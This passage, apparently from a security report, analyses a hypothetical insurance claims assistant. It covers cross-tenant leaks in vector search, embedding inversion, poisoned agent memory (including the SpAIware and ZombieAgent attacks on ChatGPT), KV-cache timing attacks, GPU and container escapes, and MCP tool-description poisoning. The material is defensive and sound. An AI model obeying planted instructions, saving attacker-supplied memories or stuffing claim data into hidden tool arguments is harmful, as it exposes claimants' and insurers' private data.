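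A shared index can also leak data without an attacker. A and B both insure houses against burst pipes, so their passages have similar embeddings, and a search by A's adjuster may return B's claim notes. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a deliberately hard case, using artificial embeddings with a similarity of about 0.95 across tenants, and found that 52% of queries leaked another tenant's data without permission checks.

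The operator can give each insurer its own index, restrict a shared search to permitted passages, or search everything and remove forbidden passages afterwards.

| Design | Cost to A and B | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Two sets of indexes, logs and settings; a second copy of any guidance that both insurers use | A query goes to the wrong index, or one credential opens both |
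| Filter before or during the search | A database that supports such filters; a correct insurer label on every passage | A query without the filter searches both insurers' passages |
| Filter after the search | Larger searches, or missing passages for the insurer with fewer close matches | The results reveal something about the passages that the filter removed |

Filtering after the search can leave too few relevant passages. If one in ten of the passages near a question belongs to A and the rest to B, the top five will contain half a passage from A on average, and the retriever would need to fetch about 50 to expect five. In *Securing the Agent*, this design leaked nothing, but the share of relevant passages found in the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (2026) finds that the number of candidates a search has to examine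 grows in proportion to the forbidden data in the index.

*Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates* (2026) shows that A's share of the passages near the question, rather than its share of the whole database, determines how many relevant passages survive. If B sold mostly motor insurance, A could own most of the passages about burst pipes even with a small share of the database.

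Late filtering can leak information too. If A's adjuster asks for five passages and receives three, the adjuster can infer that two hidden passages were close to the question. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) demonstrates attacks that recover the protected text itself in two case studies of databases that filter after searching. The attacks work best when the attacker can send any query directly to the database. The paper leaves open whether they would work through an application with fixed queries, such as the claims assistant.

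Restricting the search itself avoids losing relevant passages, according to *Securing the Agent*. *RedMem-Store* (2026), which examines databases that hold many users' memories, describes how two popular products speed up such searches. Qdrant can group each tenant's data and build an index for each tenant inside a shared collection, while Milvus assigns tenants to a fixed number of shared partitions. The filter must still contain the correct insurer's name, which the orchestrating program should take from the login token that the gateway verified, because a document can influence anything the model writes.

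Separate indexes require more resources per tenant. *RedMem-Store* lists the indexes, logs and settings that every collection needs, which would be a substantial overhead for a service with a million users. *Don't Stir the Pot!* gives an example in which separate indexes increase storage by half because they duplicate passages that several groups may read. This overhead is small for two insurers, and giving each a separate index with its own credential is safer. Inside A's index, the operator can filter by claim during the search, since an index for every claim would be wasteful.

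### Old permissions and direct access

Copying a document into an index also copies its permissions as they stood that day. Suppose A moves an adjuster off the burst-pipe claim because the claimant is a relative. Object storage immediately blocks the adjuster from opening the estimate, but the passages in the vector database still carry the old list of readers, so the assistant can quote the estimate to the adjuster.

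If the operator updates the labels every night, this gap can last a day. Sending each change to the index immediately shortens the gap, but a lost update can leave it open indefinitely. The retriever can instead check each passage's current permissions in object storage before returning it. This check slows every question, and it fails if the passage is no longer linked to its original file. Saved summaries and cached answers need the same check because they may contain the same text.

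These checks protect only the route through the retriever. In November 2025, Milvus's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-64513, a flaw that let a caller skip authentication and gain administrative access to the database. An attacker who exploited it could read every insurer's passages in a shared database, regardless of the retriever's filter. The operator also needs to keep the database off the public internet, install updates promptly and restrict who can copy its backups.

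Confidential computing, in which a processor protects data in use even from the cloud provider, may not fully cover an agent's stored data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys this technology. In its model of a typical agent, the protected area contains the agent and its local memory, but the retrieval database and external storage are outside it or only partly inside.

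### Recovering text from embeddings

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its embedding, even when a system doesn't store the original passage. Some systems leave out the passages on the assumption that a list of numbers reveals little. The vec2text method uses a trained model to guess the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of the health-related texts and 24.5% of the general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. A line in a claim file that gives someone's diagnosis and medication could easily be that short. Recovering several hundred words exactly is harder,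 but a partial recovery that reveals a name and an illness might be enough for blackmail.

Newer attacks require less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several, including ALGEN, which needs a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Both also require querying the embedding model, which is a weak obstacle when the operator uses a commercial model that anyone can rent.

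Adding random noise to embeddings makes inversion harder but can distort the meaning that the search relies on. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies every embedding by a secret number. An attacker can undo this by dividing each embedding by its length, as the cosine formula does. The operator should therefore give embeddings of medical reports the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the reports themselves.

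### Memory that the agent writes

Long-term memory lets an assistant carry facts and preferences from one conversation to another. It is usually another searchable store, or a list that the application adds to every context window. Either the agent or a separate model that reads the conversation afterward selects what to save. If the claims assistant saves "insurer A pays this plumber at the new account number" after reading the plumber's estimate, the plumber can influence conversations about other claims.

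ChatGPT's memory feature is an early example. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Johann Rehberger, whose attack on Claude Code the previous section covered, found a way to turn the feature into spyware, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

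The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to read an untrusted document or web page. Instructions in that text made the model save a memory containing an instruction to send all future messages and replies to the attacker. The memory was present in every new conversation. ChatGPT then added an image to each reply, with the user's words in the image's web address. The macOS app requested the image from the attacker's server to display it, and the request delivered the words. The image could be invisible, so the user saw a normal conversation.

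Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but the check ran in the user's app and only the web version had it. The iOS app stayed vulnerable, as did the macOS and Android apps when they came out in 2024. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. Rehberger sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

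The fix stopped attackers from stealing messages through images, but documents and web pages could still plant memories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats ChatGPT's memory as part of the trusted computing base, because the system relies on it as a true record of the user's wishes, and argues that third-party text should never have been able to change it. The paper also criticizes letting the app contact any server at any time. Checking either memory writes or outbound connections would have stopped the theft, but only checking memory writes would also have prevented false memories from misleading the user.

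Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another ChatGPT attack, in which a shared file planted an instruction in memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each of the user's questions.

### How often memory poisoning works

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured the stages of such an attack separately: whether the system stored a false memory, whether it later retrieved the memory, and whether the memory then changed the model's behaviour. When models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs in the attack documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Of the memories designed to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

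When the user's later request was related to the false memory, a model that selected memories retrieved it 90 to 98% of the time, compared with 3 to 18% for unrelated requests. Counting all the stages together, the attack changed behaviour in 41 to 74% of related conversations and 3 to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. It rarely worked on unrelated requests. A false bank account for a plumber would therefore cause harm mostly when an adjuster asked about payment, and a general test of the assistant might miss it.

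The same team tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product stored the false memory in 24 cases. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so this result is weak evidence of how often a new one would succeed.

The design of the memory also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent with five memory systems, planting a single instruction in a tool result and following the agent through later tasks. The instruction affected at least one later task in 15% of runs with Mem0, which extracts facts from a conversation, and in 46% with A-MEM, which keeps linked notes. After the researchers tuned the wording to each memory system, the rates ranged from 30% to 71%. A long history of ordinary conversations reduced the effect and eliminated it with Letta, but 45% of runs with Memora still went wrong at least once.

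*MemPoison* (2026) found that memories written from tool results or other agents' messages corrupted later answers more often than those written from user input. Tool results and other agents' messages are the main sources of new facts for an autonomous agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that writing and retrieving memories more freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

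### Provenance, write controls and deletion

A provenance record gives the origin of a passage or memory, including the uploader, insurer, original file and date. The retriever can use it to exclude claimants' text when a question is about cover, and the operator can use it to find every passage from a suspicious file. The record cannot show that the text is true. An estimate that really came from a plumber may still be dishonest, for example, and Kumar and Sahaym leave such fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources outside the scope of their work.

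Provenance also becomes less useful when a model combines sources. If the assistant writes one memory after reading the policy, the adjuster's message and the estimate, nobody can reliably tell which source led to a given sentence. The operator can give the memory the lowest trust level of anything in the context window. That rule is safe, but most of the assistant's memories would then be trusted no more than a claimant's upload.

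Write controls act earlier, by limiting what the model saves to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested system prompts that told the model not to save memories from outside documents. The best prompt cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2%, and the rate for Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. Attacks adapted to that prompt raised the rates to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

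As a stricter control, the orchestrating program could refuse all memory writes once a claimant's text has entered the context window. The same rule would have to cover any separate program that writes memories after the conversation ends. The assistant would then save very little from claims work, since nearly every claim includes an upload. The operator could let adjusters approve individual memories, but an adjuster who sees forty requests a day may stop reading them. An adjuster who does read them might still approve the plumber's new account number because it looks like an ordinary update.

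Deletion has to reach every copy. Removing the estimate from object storage leaves its passages and embeddings in the vector database unless another program removes them too. Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo* quotes OpenAI's warning that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not erase the memories saved from it. The program that writes memories may also summarise or rephrase the attacker's words, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so a search for the exact words may fail.

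Poisoned memories can also produce new ones. An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and the record then looks like an established practice. In *MemoryDojo*'s tests of A-MEM with tuned wording, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text included at least one entry that the system had written or changed after the original attack. Deleting only the original entry would have left those later entries in place.

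The operator could restore the whole memory from a backup made before the attack, but would lose every legitimate memory added since then. Choosing the right backup requires knowing when the attack happened. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, notes that the planting and activation of an attack may occur at different times and in different parts of the system. The first visible sign might be a payment to the wrong account, months after the estimate arrived.

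## Model servers and shared GPUs

After retrieval, the orchestrating program sends the finished context window to the model server. For a few seconds, the burst-pipe claim and one of insurer B's claims may both be in the same GPU memory in readable form.

### How a request runs

The server first processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the server keeps them in GPU memory in the key-value (KV) cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time and adds each new token's keys and values to the cache.

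A scheduler decides which requests the GPU works on. Sun and Xiao (2026, *Where the Savings Go*) examined ten serving engines, the programs that run a model for many users at once, and found that all work in steps. In each step, the scheduler collects a batch of requests up to a fixed number of tokens, runs the model once over the batch and releases the results. The limit for vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, was 2,048 tokens on the GPU they tested. A 5,000-token claim file from A would need at least three steps, and a short question from B could share the last one.

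The serving engine usually runs in a container, a package that has its own files and libraries but uses the host's operating system kernel. A container runtime starts the container, and the GPU driver passes the engine's commands to the hardware. What two tenants share depends on how the operator and the cloud provider divide the GPU.

| Arrangement | What each tenant has alone | What tenants may still share |
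|---|---|---|
| A whole GPU each | The GPU and its memory until the job ends | The host's kernel, driver and main memory |
| Hardware partitioning | A fixed portion of the GPU's processors, cache and memory | The physical chip, its driver and its link to the host |
| Time-slicing | The processors during its turns, and its own map of memory addresses | The memory chips, the caches and the driver |
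| One model server for everyone | Nothing in hardware | The engine, the model, the scheduler and the KV cache's memory |

The claims assistant uses the last arrangement, so only the serving engine's code keeps A's text away from B. The other rows matter because the cloud provider may place an unrelated customer's job on the same GPU or host. Dividing the hardware doesn't remove every leak. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites published isolation flaws in Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's form of hardware partitioning. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a leak between separate GPUs in one machine.

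### From the container to the host

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, needs high privileges on the host. *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that Wiz researchers reported at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025. Whenever a container started, the toolkit ran a setup program on the host with full privileges. That program took some of its settings from the container image, the file that the runtime uses to build the container, so whoever built the image could make the program load their own code and take over the host. The toolkit was another confused deputy, because it used the host's authority on behalf of whoever built the image.

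MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected. NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Operators who couldn't upgrade could switch off the setup program.

Wiz had disclosed a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, the year before, and another flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a race condition in which an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. The flaw has a severity of 8.5, affects versions up to 1.19.0, and is fixed in 1.19.1.

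These flaws are most dangerous on cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. An adjuster can't give the claims assistant a container image, but a supplier could ship the operator a tampered one, and another customer of the cloud provider could attack from the same host. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier around containers, such as a virtual machine. If each virtual machine holds only one customer's work, an attacker who escapes from a container still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach another customer's.

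### What a faster answer reveals

A serving engine can save work when two prompts begin with the same text, because it can reuse the stored keys and values. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how engines find such matches. The engine divides each prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens in vLLM, and computes an identifier for each block from its tokens and the previous block's identifier:

id₀ = H(first 16 tokens)

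idⱼ = H(idⱼ₋₁, next 16 tokens)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Two blocks have the same identifier only if their prompts match from the first token through the end of the block. The formula doesn't include the tenant, so a prompt from B can reuse blocks that A's prompt created.

B has to send the same words to get a match, so B doesn't receive any of A's text. But a match lets the engine skip part of the computation, so the answer starts sooner. Someone who has a claimant's medical report could use the timing to find out whether an insurer had recently processed it.

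Earlier attacks timed the response to the matching prompt itself. Sun and Xiao found that a match also speeds up every request waiting behind it in the queue. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore surround a test prompt with short requests and time those instead of the test prompt.

Sun and Xiao measured the attack while replaying recorded production traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity. An attacker could tell from a single test prompt whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of 0.98 or more. The advantage is the share of "yes" answers when the text is in the cache minus the share when it isn't, for example 99% minus 1%.

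The attacker needs the exact text from the first token onwards and has to test it before the engine discards the blocks. Providers say they keep them for between five minutes and 24 hours. Other requests can also disrupt the measurement. On the tested GPU, an attacker could get a short measuring period free of other requests 80% of the time only if fewer than about ten arrived per second. Recovering an unknown prompt takes many more tests, but *Mirage* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PromptPeek, that does so by trying possible continuations.

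Adjusters at B would find the attack difficult, because the orchestrating program writes the beginning of every prompt. If it starts each prompt with the name of the company, A's prompts never match B's. The risk is greater when customers can write the whole prompt themselves, as they can with most hosted models.

### The cost of separate caches

Providers can't hide a match from Sun and Xiao's attack by delaying only the response that the match speeds up, because the requests behind it still move forward. Random delays on every response have to be long. On an idle server, reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the match and how the attacker arranged the requests.

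If B's requests run faster because of text that A sent, B can learn something about A by observing the speed. Sun and Xiao also prove that, in general, one tenant's benefit from text that k other accounts wrote is at most proportional to k times the leakage the provider allows. If the provider allows no leakage, only the provider can benefit from the saved work.

The reliable remedy is to give each tenant a separate cache by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the first identifier:

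id₀ = H(salt, first 16 tokens)

Every later identifier depends on the first, so A's blocks and B's blocks no longer match. On the GPU that Sun and Xiao tested, each lost 1,024-token match adds about 68 milliseconds, and each lost 4,096-token match adds about 300. A would still reuse its own earlier prompts. For two insurers, the delay would mostly affect the first request from each after the cache had discarded the shared instructions, and it would be small for claims work.

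Companies that sell access to hosted models already limit their caches to an organisation, workspace or account. If the operator used one account for both insurers, A and B would still share a cache, because the provider couldn't tell them apart. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that the program that can identify the boundary supply the salt. In the claims assistant, the orchestrating program could choose the salt based on the insurer's identity in the verified login token.

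### Leftover data and flipped bits

GPU memory can still contain one job's data when the next job starts. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which leftover GPU memory leaked rendered images and the outputs of machine-learning models. Even when each tenant has a whole GPU, the memory has to be erased before another customer gets the same GPU.

An attacker can also change data in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have studied it on ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

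*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such flips on a separate graphics card. It found eight on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. The researchers used the flips to make a model less accurate. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips to alter the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory a program can reach, and showed that an ordinary program could gain control of the whole machine.

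Error-correcting memory seemed a sufficient defence while flips were this rare, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on. It stores extra check bits with the data, so the GPU can correct one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. If three bits flip, the GPU can "correct" the data wrongly without detecting the error.

On the A6000, Lin and colleagues produced 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, they still triggered about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on cloud systems.

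They also took over the host with error correction on. In 94 uncorrectable errors, they found 26 that suited their attack, along with one unnoticed triple flip. Even a detected double flip helped, because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which could use the corrupted page table in that time. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The double-flip attack worked only if the host had switched off the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which main memory a device can reach, but the triple-flip attack worked with it on.

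The operator's exposure depends on the GPU it rents. Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on four workstation cards from one NVIDIA generation. They caused none on the newer cards they tested with the same type of memory, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use. An operator that rented older workstation cards to save money would therefore be more exposed. The team rented three of the four vulnerable cards from a cloud provider that offered no way to turn on error correction.

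### Model files and inference servers

The model server has to load the model from object storage before it can answer requests. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding a program's objects. Those instructions can call ordinary functions, so a tampered file can run code with the server's permissions when loaded. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of their layout.

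The operator can reject any model file that isn't in the safetensors format and compare each accepted file with a fingerprint the supplier published. Neither check covers the Python code that some suppliers ship with a model, so somebody has to review that code like any other program. A safe format also doesn't reveal whether the supplier trained the model to misbehave.

An attacker who exploited a flaw in the serving engine would gain access to everything the engine holds without having to escape the container. In May, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) told users of its Triton Inference Server to install release r26.03 or later. The claims assistant's operator can also reduce the danger by letting only the orchestrating program connect to the model server. An attacker would then have to reach the flaw through a prompt or take over the orchestrating program first.

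All these attacks are demonstrations by researchers. Sun and Xiao attacked their own servers, and Lin and colleagues attacked GPUs they bought or rented. Wiz's earlier work came closer to real harm, because its researchers used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two live cloud services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266, but its assessment dates from the day after Wiz published the details. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows the same assessment for the newer flaw on the day it was published. Both assessments were made too early to show much about what criminals did later.

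### Confidential computing

The attacks so far come from other tenants or suppliers. The cloud provider's own administrators can normally read a customer's prompts too, because they control the host. Confidential computing uses the hardware to keep them out. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works on an NVIDIA H100, partly by intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU. A request from A would go through these steps:

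1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software doesn't have.
2. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, and they derive keys from it for the link between them.
3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. In Gu and colleagues' test, 99.78% of register reads from the host returned zero.
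4. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports of the software and firmware that they have loaded. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with approved values. This is attestation.
5. If the reports match, insurer A's key service releases the key that the virtual machine needs to decrypt A's data.
6. The virtual machine encrypts each prompt for the GPU and puts it in a buffer that both can reach. The GPU copies the prompt into its protected memory and decrypts it there. The answer returns the same way.

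The data is in plaintext inside the GPU's memory, where access controls protect it. The GPU can erase protected memory before another customer uses it. However, Gu and colleagues found that a hostile host could observe some details of the commands sent between the driver and the GPU, and might be able to reorder or repeat them, although it couldn't read their contents.

The slowdown from this protection varies with the hardware and software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the same models with and without protection on a Google Cloud machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, made the same comparison on the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

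| Test | Setting | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | First token 21.8% later, 15.0% fewer tokens per second |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | First token 27.8% later, 17.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Tuned software, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
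| Asad and Grunseid, B200s | Unpatched software, or long prompts with short answers | 30 to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training a model | 10 to 13% |

Most of the avoidable overhead comes from sending commands to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, because it had to cross an encrypted channel. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step ran 2.41 times slower in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, it ran only 1.04 times slower. The operator should therefore measure the overhead with its own software before deciding that confidential mode is too slow. The claims assistant reads long files and often writes short replies, which was one of the cases with high overhead.

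### Attacks on the hardware's promises

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys that sign the reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted one of these keys from an Intel server whose attestation status was up to date. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data produces the same ciphertext, and the team recovered the key by matching repeated patterns.

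With this key, an attacker can sign a false report for any machine. The team ran unprotected GPU work and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. In the claims assistant, A's key service would accept the false reports and release its key to a machine that anyone with administrator access could read.

Intel (2025) says that its protection does not cover such physical attacks, and mentions two earlier ones, Wiretap and Battering RAM, against servers with the previous type of memory. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. They suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors on a list of known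 ones.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone, without physical access to the machine, to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Confidential computing still protects A from a curious administrator who has only ordinary access to the host. It gives much less protection against a cloud provider willing to open its own servers, so A still has to trust the provider's physical security.

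### An encrypted prompt with an instruction inside

Suppose all this protection works and the claimant uploads the plumber's estimate with the hidden white paragraph. The cloud provider's administrators see only encrypted data. The virtual machine sends the paragraph to the GPU with the rest of A's prompt, the GPU decrypts it, and the model reads the instruction to attach another claimant's file. Attestation has confirmed that the approved software is running, but it doesn't check the instructions in the documents that software processes.

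If the model follows the injected instructions, the attack continues as it would without encryption. In Forough and colleagues' model of an agent, the tools and the retrieval database are wholly or partly outside the protected area. Encryption also prevents the cloud provider from scanning prompts for attacks, so the operator has to do any scanning inside the virtual machine.

Confidential computing also does not separate A from B while they share a model server. Both insurers' prompts would be readable inside the same virtual machine, and a faster answer could still reveal a shared prefix. The operator could run a confidential virtual machine with its own GPU for each insurer, but this would require a second copy of the model and may often leave a GPU idle.

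## The Model Context Protocol: how models are connected to tools

A model that follows a hidden instruction can act on it only through the assistant's tools. The claims assistant connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and other major AI companies have since adopted. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries.

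### From a list of tools to a call

The orchestrating program is the host and has one client for each server. Suppose the operator adds a weather service from an outside supplier so that adjusters can check whether it froze on the night a pipe burst.

Each connection uses one of two standard transports. With stdio, short for standard input and output, the client starts the server as a program on its own machine and exchanges messages with it directly. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that a local server typically serves one client and a remote server many. The claims database server could run on the same machine as the orchestrating program and connect over stdio, while the weather service runs on its supplier's machines.

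A call then takes six steps:

1. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the arguments that the tool accepts.
3. The host combines the lists from all the servers and adds them to the context window.
4. The model returns the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
5. The client sends them to the right server in a `tools/call` request.
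6. The server runs the tool, and the host adds the result to the context window.

The weather service's reply in step 2 might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "past_weather",
      "description": "Returns the lowest temperature on a past date. Use it to check claims about frost.",
      "inputSchema": {
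        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "postcode": {"type": "string"},
          "date": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["postcode", "date"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

Under the last two fields, the client may reuse the list for five minutes, but shared caches must not store it. The supplier writes the description as free text, and the model reads it to decide when to use the tool. The supplier can therefore put text into the context window in step 3, before anyone has called the tool, and again with the result in step 6.

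### What the July 2026 specification changed

Under the November 2025 specification, a client using HTTP began with a handshake, and the server replied with a session ID that the client had to send with every later request. This tied the client to one copy of the server, unless all copies shared a session store. The final specification of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences.

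| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a connection | A handshake, then a session ID | No handshake; each request gives its protocol version and what the client supports |
| Information kept between calls | The server can store it under the session ID, which the model doesn't see | The server returns a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument |
| List of tools | Can differ between connections | Can differ with the caller's permissions, but not between connections |
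| Questions to the user during a call | The server sends the client a request over an open connection | The server returns its questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers |
| Extensions | No formal process for adopting them | Official extensions, including interfaces that servers supply |

The new way of asking questions removes servers' ability to send requests to clients, which the NSA had criticised in May. Along with its questions, the server can now return a block of state that the client sends back with the answers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate gives the example of a server that asks whether to delete three files, where the state contains the list of files in an encoding that anyone can read and rewrite. A malicious client could change the list after the user agreed, so the server needs to sign the state or otherwise verify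 it.

Servers can also supply interactive web pages through an extension called MCP Apps. A page might let the adjuster choose a date on a temperature chart. The host displays each page in a sandboxed frame, and actions started from the page go through the same consent process as other tool calls. Servers declare their page templates in advance so that the host can review them. The frame separates the supplier's page from the rest of the assistant, but the page could still show the adjuster a form with a password field. Akamai, which sells security services, warns of this kind of phishing because users may trust anything that appears inside their assistant.

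Old and new versions will coexist for some time. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes how a new client falls back to the old handshake if a local server doesn't answer a test message in time. An operator with both old and new servers has to protect both session IDs and handles.

### Why the server must check every handle

Suppose the operator adds a server that books repairs. The model calls it to create a booking, receives the handle "1042" and passes it in later calls to set the date and choose the plumber. If the server accepts any existing handle, an adjuster at B who sends "1041" might open one of A's bookings.

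Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, calls a handle "a name, not a capability". An MCP handle should only identify the booking, whereas Hardy's capabilities also gave permission. The server should decide separately whether the caller may open the booking. It must check this on every request because no session carries over the result of an earlier check, and the next request may reach a copy of the server that has never dealt with this caller.

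Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each record under both the handle and the user's identity, which the server takes from a verified login token. If B then requested "1042", the server would look for B's booking 1042 and find nothing. It also recommends random handles that expire. These matter most on servers without logins, where anyone who has the handle can use it.

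In the claims assistant, this check can't yet distinguish insurer A from insurer B because the MCP servers receive the same service credential for both. The operator has to give each insurer its own credential or pass on an identity that the server can verify.

Backslash Security argues that stealing handles will replace stealing session IDs because a handle, unlike a session ID, appears in the conversation. A handle in the context window can end up in a log, a saved memory or a reply. But a stolen handle is of little use if the server properly checks that the caller is allowed to use it. This check helps less when one adjuster has two claims open. A planted instruction could make the model send the handle for the wrong claim, and the server would accept it because the adjuster is allowed to open both.

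### Instructions in a tool's description

Tool poisoning in MCP means planting instructions in a tool's description or other text that defines it. Suppose the weather service's supplier adds an optional "notes" argument and uses the description to tell the model to put the details of the claim there. The model might then send the claimant's name and address with an ordinary request for the temperature. The call would pass a check against the input schema, because the supplier wrote the schema too. The operator could prevent this by writing its own schema that accepts only a postcode and a date.

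*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) tested four tool-poisoning attacks on seven applications that use MCP. Five of the seven did not check the text of tool definitions before giving it to the model. In one attack, the model put stolen credentials into an argument called "sidenote". Claude Desktop and Cline showed the argument when they asked the user to approve the call, but users had to scroll sideways to read all of it. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but this is a weak protection if the stolen data is outside the visible part of the window and the user has already approved twenty similar requests.

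The team's experiment shows that applications running the same model can differ in safety. It doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because six of the seven applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only Gemini CLI used a different model. Huang and colleagues also describe MCPTox, an earlier test that did vary the model. It ran 1,312 malicious cases, based on tools from 45 live servers, against 20 agents. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

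Such demonstrations don't show how many real servers contain poisoned descriptions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for them in the official public registry, where anyone can publish a server. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the August snapshot. An automated scanner searched for text such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or hide actions from the user, and found no poisoned tools.

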